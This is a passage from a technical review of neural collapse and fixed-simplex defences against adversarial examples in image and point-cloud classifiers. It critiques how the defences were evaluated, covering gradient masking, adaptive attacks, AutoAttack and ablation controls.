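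NC1 is a property of the training features. Feature compression, as Gao and colleagues define it, depends on the direction of the network's gradient, and compressibility, as Barsbey and colleagues define it, depends on the network's weights. Unlike NC1, neither property requires the features of a class to coincide.

A network could discard almost all of an image without collapsing. For example, it could keep only one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. If that number, after rescaling, averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, NC1 is 0.25 and the features are still widely scattered.

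A network's fragility depends on which directions it still responds to, and how strongly. Discarding information is not harmful in itself. A robust network must not respond to any small change an attacker might make, so near the training images it must discard more information than a fragile one does.

Adversarially trained networks are the clearest evidence that NC1 doesn't cause fragility, since they collapse and still classify perturbed training images correctly. This is consistent with the averaging theory. If adversarial training on the 100-cluster data uses a radius of 0.3R, an averaging network misclassifies the attacked centres, so its adversarial loss can't approach zero. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster still classifies these centres correctly, because the correct neuron responds with at least 0.4 and no other neuron responds. If a later layer merges the clusters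 of each label, the network is both collapsed and robust.

The 100-cluster network is fragile if it merges the different kinds of image within a class in its first layer, but not if it merges them after the thresholds. NC1 at the last layer is the same in both cases, which suggests measuring how early a network merges them. Min and Vidal's stable rank is the closest existing measure, but they applied it only to networks with a single hidden layer. In a deep network, one could label the subgroups within each class, such as breeds of dog, and track how well each layer still separates them under standard and adversarial training.

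## Defences that build the simplex in, 2018 to 2026

According to the theories of fragility, the problem lies in the layers before the last one. If so, setting the last layer's geometry by hand should do little to stop an attack, whereas the 2020 claim implies that it should help. Researchers have built several defences that set this geometry by hand, the first of them two years before neural collapse was named. Its successor had a sizeable reported gain in robustness on images, but a better attack removed it. The most recent defence, for three-dimensional shapes, has a much larger reported gain, but its evaluation describes no attack designed to break it.

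### Fixed class centres

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, studied an idealised problem in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. They approximated the robustness of a linear classifier by half the smallest distance between two class means. They proved that only a simplex maximises this distance among means that sum to zero and have length at most r. The resulting feature margin, 0.745r for ten classes, is the same as the one that follows from the 2020 theorem.

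The algorithm used by Pang and colleagues places the class centres one at a time, starting with (1, 0, 0, …). Each later centre gets a first coordinate that makes its cosine with the first centre −1/(C−1), where C is the number of classes, a second coordinate that does the same for the second centre, and so on. A final coordinate brings its length to one. For three classes, the centres are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). Pang and colleagues then multiplied every centre by 10, a length they chose by cross-validation.

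The network computes a feature z and gives class k, whose centre is μ_k, a probability proportional to exp(−‖z − μ_k‖²/2). Training minimises cross-entropy on clean images. The centres all have the same length, so the squared lengths cancel and the probabilities depend only on the products ⟨z, μ_k⟩. The method is therefore a linear classifier whose weights are fixed at the corners of a simplex while the earlier layers are trained.

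The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 under the basic iterative method and under a targeted version that aims for the class with the lowest predicted probability. Pixel values span a range of one. Without an attack, the ordinary network scored 92.9% and the simplex network 92.0%.

| l∞ radius | Ordinary, untargeted | Simplex, untargeted | Ordinary, targeted | Simplex, targeted |
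|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 5.5% | 91.2% | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| 0.12 | 4.1% | 90.1% | 0.3% | 42.5% |
| 0.20 | 4.2% | 89.7% | 0.6% | 31.2% |

The untargeted results for the simplex network overstate its robustness. Any image that a targeted attack pushes into a chosen wrong class also counts as a success for an untargeted attack. At a radius of 0.20, the targeted attack fooled the network on 68.8% of the images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 31.2%, and the untargeted attack missed most of the adversarial perturbations that exist. The network's accuracy under the untargeted attack also fell by only 1.5 points while the radius grew fivefold, to a size at which people can easily see the change to the image.

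The Carlini–Wagner attack, run for up to 10,000 steps per setting, fooled both networks on nearly every image. With pixel values from 0 to 255, it needed an average distortion of 2.80 for the simplex network and 0.67 for the ordinary one. This is better evidence of a gain, although attacks of this type give only an upper bound on the shortest perturbation.

### Saturated losses

The length of the centres can explain why the untargeted attack failed. Suppose a feature sits on its centre μ_y, which has length 10. The score of the correct class is 100 and every other score is about −11, so each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻¹¹¹, or 6 × 10⁻⁴⁹. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and anything much smaller is rounded to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the feature, Σ p_k μ_k − μ_y, is then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction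 to follow.

An l∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient interferes with it only when rounding turns the entries into zeros or noise. A targeted attack avoids this problem because its gradient is μ_y − μ_t for target class t, a vector of length 14.9. The gap between the targeted and untargeted columns is consistent with this explanation.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist near the input, but the network's gradients no longer lead to them. A defence built on a simplex is prone to gradient masking because the simplex is meant to produce large, equal gaps between the scores.

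### Pulling the features onto the centres

The next version removed the softmax from training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the same fixed centres but minimised

½‖z − μ_y‖²,

which they named the Max-Mahalanobis center loss. It is zero only if every feature lies on its class's corner, so it imposes NC1 and NC2 together. They objected that cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, and can keep falling while features drift apart. Dense clusters, they argued, would give each feature more neighbours from which to learn robustly. But the density is in feature space. The training images stay as sparse as before, and the attacker moves the images.

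With this loss, a ResNet-32 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, against 3.6% with cross-entropy, and its clean accuracy hardly changed. As a control, Pang and colleagues replaced the simplex with random centres of the same length, and that network kept 18.4% accuracy under the same attack. About 70% of the apparent gain therefore came from pulling features to fixed points, and the rest came from arranging those points as a simplex. Random directions in many dimensions are already nearly at right angles, so the simplex widens the margin only slightly.

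They also retested the 2018 method. Ten steps of targeted PGD at a radius of 8/255 (0.031) reduced its accuracy to 1% or less. The reported accuracy in 2018 was 70.0% under a targeted attack at the larger radius of 0.04. The two experiments used separately trained networks and different attacks. In the 2018 attack, the steps added up to exactly the radius, so an image could reach the limit only by moving in a straight line. In the retest, the ten steps of 2/255 added up to two and a half times the radius, so an image could change direction and still reach the limit.

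### The attack of 2020

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, including the 2019 loss, and weakened all of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. For the 2019 loss, their first clue was that the largest class score was usually near 0 and the others near −200. The scores take these values because the network scores each class by the negative squared distance to its centre, and with centres of length 10, the squared distance between two corners of a ten-class simplex is 222.

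Dividing the scores by a constant, which makes cross-entropy less saturated, reduced the accuracy from 24% to 18%. This was already a warning, because rescaling the scores doesn't change any prediction. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and instead minimised ‖z − μ_t‖² for each wrong class t, counting the attack as a success if any target worked. This reduced the accuracy of this version of the defence to under 0.5% at the usual radius of 0.031.

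The two papers disagree about the original tests. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the defence came without an adaptive evaluation and that its tests maximised cross-entropy. Pang and colleagues describe adaptive attacks that use the distance loss itself, including one that pulls features towards a target centre. On either account, the untargeted attack was weak. It increases ½‖z − μ_y‖², whose gradient, z − μ_y, vanishes at the centre, where training puts the features. The loss also grows in every direction from the centre, including directions that cause no error. A feature that moves from μ_y to 3μ_y is far from its centre but still nearest to it, so the network still classifies the image correctly. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent, since even a perfect optimiser could raise it without causing an error. Minimising the distance to a wrong centre avoids both problems,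 and trying all nine wrong centres finds adversarial examples for images that resist some of the targets.

### Checks for masked gradients

Pang and colleagues had looked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients by comparing the loss at nearby images. Under the untargeted version, accuracy fell from 57% to 37% as they increased the number of comparisons per step from 128 to 8,192, approaching the PGD figure. They took this as evidence against masking. But an attack that doesn't use the computed gradient detects only failures in which that gradient misrepresents the loss. If the loss is a poor guide to misclassification, PGD and SPSA can give similar results that both overestimate robustness.

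Larger radii provide a separate check. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can beat guessing. Tramèr and colleagues applied this test to another of the thirteen defences, which assigns each class a binary code and picks the nearest code word. Its original evaluation reported almost 40% accuracy at that radius. They used a better loss and several restarts to reduce its accuracy at a radius of 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

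An attack also has to run long enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that combines several varied networks. Tripling the step size lowered its accuracy from 48% to 26%, and then taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second type of attack brought it to zero.

AutoAttack combines several of these precautions. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, used two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss that ignores the overall scale of the scores. They added FAB, which searches for short perturbations, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail, and the settings stay the same for every model, so a defender can't weaken the attack by tuning it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation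 via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard that lists AutoAttack accuracy for more than 120 defended models next to the best known accuracy for each. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed suite can replace an adaptive attack, and their results support this, since no single strategy broke all thirteen defences.

### Latent Point Collapse

Instead of choosing the centres in advance, Sbailò and Ghiringhelli (2025), in *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, let training find them. They insert a linear layer with few dimensions before the classifier and minimise

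cross-entropy + γ‖z‖²,

where z is the output of the new layer and γ is large. The penalty pulls every feature towards the origin, while cross-entropy keeps the classes apart. Under this tension, the features of a class shrink to one point. The objective resembles the unconstrained features model of Zhu and colleagues, who also penalised features, but with a much heavier penalty.

The points settle on corners of a hypercube, so each coordinate takes one of two values. These corners can form a simplex, but they do not have to. For example, alternate corners of a cube form a regular tetrahedron. A simplex with C vertices does not fit in a layer with fewer than C − 1 dimensions.

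Sbailò and Ghiringhelli report marked gains in robustness to input perturbations, and argue that collapse near the origin makes the network Lipschitz continuous. This argument doesn't explain the gains. The guaranteed radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, and they say both are proportional to the distance of the collapse points from the origin, so moving the points closer to the origin doesn't change the radius. The position of the training features also doesn't limit how steeply the network's output changes between them, as the two networks in the earlier one-dimensional example showed.

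A defence can also impose compact, well-separated classes at every layer by giving each layer its own local objective. This would at least act on the layers where, according to the theories, the weakness lies. But the averaging networks merge the different kinds of image within a class too early, which suggests that compactness in the first layers could hurt as easily as help.

### 3D-ANC

The largest reported gain comes from outside image classification. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) classify point clouds, each a set of 2,048 points in space that represents an object's shape. An attacker can shift, add or delete points. The main dataset, ModelNet40, has 40 classes of very unequal size, with about 900 chairs and fewer than a tenth as many bowls. Some classes, such as desks and tables, also have nearly the same shape.

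The defence replaces the last layer with a fixed simplex of weight vectors w_k and trains the features with

(⟨w_k, h⟩ − s)² / 2s,

where k is the correct class and s is the largest product that the preset limits on the lengths of w_k and h allow. The loss is zero when the feature has full length and points along its class's weight vector. Huang and colleagues found that a fixed simplex alone slightly reduced clean accuracy on two of their three networks, and added two components:

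- Representation-balanced learning lets the simplex rotate as a whole during training, without changing its shape. Rotating the features would have the same effect on the scores, so this component should mainly make training easier, unless the feature layer restricts which directions are available.
- The feature direction loss raises the cosine between a feature and the mean of its own class, and lowers the cosine with the mean of the nearest wrong class. It starts after ten epochs, once the means have become informative.

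None of this involves adversarial training, but the system also removes points that are unusually far from their two nearest neighbours before it classifies an object.

The ablation compares accuracy averaged over five attacks. The undefended networks average 39.5% (PointNet), 27.2% (DGCNN) and 47.5% (PCT). The table gives the gain over these figures in percentage points.

| Components | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
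|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simplex | 38.1 | 47.5 | 28.3 |
| Simplex and rotation | 34.5 | 38.0 | 29.0 |
| Simplex and direction loss | 31.7 | 48.6 | 29.2 |
| All three | 39.3 | 53.7 | 29.8 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first step. Together, the two added components contribute 1.2, 6.2 and 1.5 points, and on PointNet either one alone is harmful. They also raise clean accuracy. On DGCNN it rises from 86.7% with the fixed simplex alone to 90.9%, compared with 88.9% with no defence.

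The first step changes both the loss and the classifier, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the simplex. The natural control would be random weight vectors, like the random centres of 2019, trained with the same squared loss. If they produced most of the gain here too, the loss would explain most of the improvement and would also be the suspected cause of any masking.

### How strong the point-cloud attacks were

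The headline result, a rise from 27.2% to 80.9% for DGCNN on ModelNet40, is an average over the first five attacks in the table below. The extended version of the paper tests DGCNN against four more attacks designed to preserve the object's shape.

| Attack | Method | Undefended | 3D-ANC | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFGM | Repeated gradient steps | 0.0% | 84.3% | 63.4% |
| G3-Pert | Shifts all points | 34.6% | 84.2% | 58.5% |
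| G3-Add | Adds 256 points | 27.4% | 69.9% | 43.2% |
| Drop | Deletes 200 points | 69.6% | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| AdvPC | Shifts points with the help of an autoencoder | 4.3% | 81.3% | 33.2% |
| KNN | Keeps neighbouring points close | 12.5% | 80.4% | 47.3% |
| GeoA3 | Limits changes in curvature | 4.8% | 31.9% | 61.4% |
| SI | Restricts the direction of each shift | 2.5% | 28.4% | 41.9% |
| HiT | Deforms less noticeable regions | 70.1% | 78.5% | 78.2% |

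An attacker can choose the most effective attack, so the lowest accuracy matters more than the average. Under the SI attack, the defended DGCNN has 28.4% accuracy and the defended PCT has 24.6%. On DGCNN, another defence does better against both SI and GeoA3. Accuracy could be lower still if an object counted as safe only when it survived all nine attacks, as in AutoAttack. The 28.4% is well above the undefended 2.5%, but that gain might not hold against an attack designed for this defence.

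Huang and colleagues don't describe any of their attacks as adaptive or gradient-free. They tuned the settings on a small validation set and list one set of values per attack, which may suit an ordinary network better than theirs. Most of the attacks minimise a score gap plus a weight times the size of the change, and the right weight depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose an object reaches the decision boundary after a shift of 0.5, the score gap falls by 10 per unit of shift, and a shift of x adds a penalty of 5x². The attacker's best shift is then 1, which is past the boundary. If the defence divides every score by ten, the same attack stops at 0.1, while the boundary is still at 0.5.

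The simplex classifier sets the scale of its own scores through s, so this could happen here. The results in the table partly fit. G3-Pert, G3-Add, AdvPC and KNN all use fixed penalty weights and leave accuracy at roughly 70% or more. SI, for which Huang and colleagues list a limit on the shift and no penalty weight, does far more damage. IFGM doesn't fit, because it also uses a limit but barely affects the defended network. However, it doesn't share the other attacks' score-gap objective and may fail through saturation instead.

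The outlier filter is another uncertainty, because the paper doesn't say whether the attacks took it into account. On an undefended DGCNN the filter raises the five-attack average only to 31.4%, so it can't explain the result by itself. It could still undo some perturbations that would otherwise fool the simplex classifier.

### The correlation of 0.96

Huang and colleagues also plotted robustness against the separation of clean features for nine versions of PointNet and found a correlation of 0.96. They measured separation with the silhouette coefficient, (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is an object's average distance to members of its own class and b is its average distance to members of the nearest other class. Like NC1, the coefficient compares scatter with separation and does not depend on overall scale.

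Four of the nine networks are versions of 3D-ANC, and they are much more robust than the other five against the attacks used. Two groups this far apart produce a high correlation even if the silhouette coefficient and robustness are unrelated within each group. Replacing the silhouette coefficient with a variable that is 1 for the four simplex networks and 0 for the rest still gives a correlation of 0.95 with robustness. The plot therefore adds very little to the finding that the simplex networks resisted these attacks. A more informative test would vary the separation among networks with the same classifier and loss.

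### Gains on top of adversarial training

Adversarial training is the harder baseline to beat, and there is reason to expect that a fixed simplex would add little to it. Adversarially trained networks already form a simplex on their training images without being forced to, so any gain would have to come on test images, where their robustness is poor.

Pang and colleagues combined their 2019 loss with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255. The table shows CIFAR-10 test accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD for networks trained against targeted or untargeted attacks.

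| Training attack | Loss | Clean | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Cross-entropy | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Targeted | Simplex centres | 83.0% | 53.5% | 45.1% |
| Untargeted | Cross-entropy | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Untargeted | Simplex centres | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

The gain at the training radius is 5.7 points in one case and 1.1 in the other. The larger gain is suspect, because doubling the radius lowers that network's accuracy by only 8 points, compared with 27 to 32 for each of the other three, and because a targeted attack at 8/255 reverses the ranking, with 67.0% for the simplex centres and 69.8% for cross-entropy. The 1.1-point gain seems more believable but is very small. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the adversarially trained versions. Against the standard version, changing the attack's loss lowered accuracy by about 24 points, so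 a similar attack on the adversarially trained versions would need only a small fraction of that effect to cancel the advantage. They also found that many defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because training against a weak attack teaches the network to resist only weak attacks.

The comparison is even less informative for point clouds. The adversarially trained DGCNN in the 3D-ANC experiments averaged 28.6% accuracy over the five attacks, 52 points below the simplex network. But it was trained on IFGM examples and kept only 22.7% accuracy against IFGM. On PointNet and PCT, adversarial training gave a lower average than no defence. Because this baseline fails against the attack it was trained on, the comparison can't show that a simplex can replace good adversarial training.

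On images, the best-supported gain from building in the simplex is about one percentage point, but none of these studies tested that network against the attack that broke its standard counterpart. A proper test would adversarially train three networks with the same loss and training schedule, one with learned final-layer weights, one with those weights fixed at random, and one with them fixed to a simplex. It would then measure robust accuracy using AutoAttack and a separate attack targeting each wrong class. The simplex's effect would be only the improvement over the fixed random weights.
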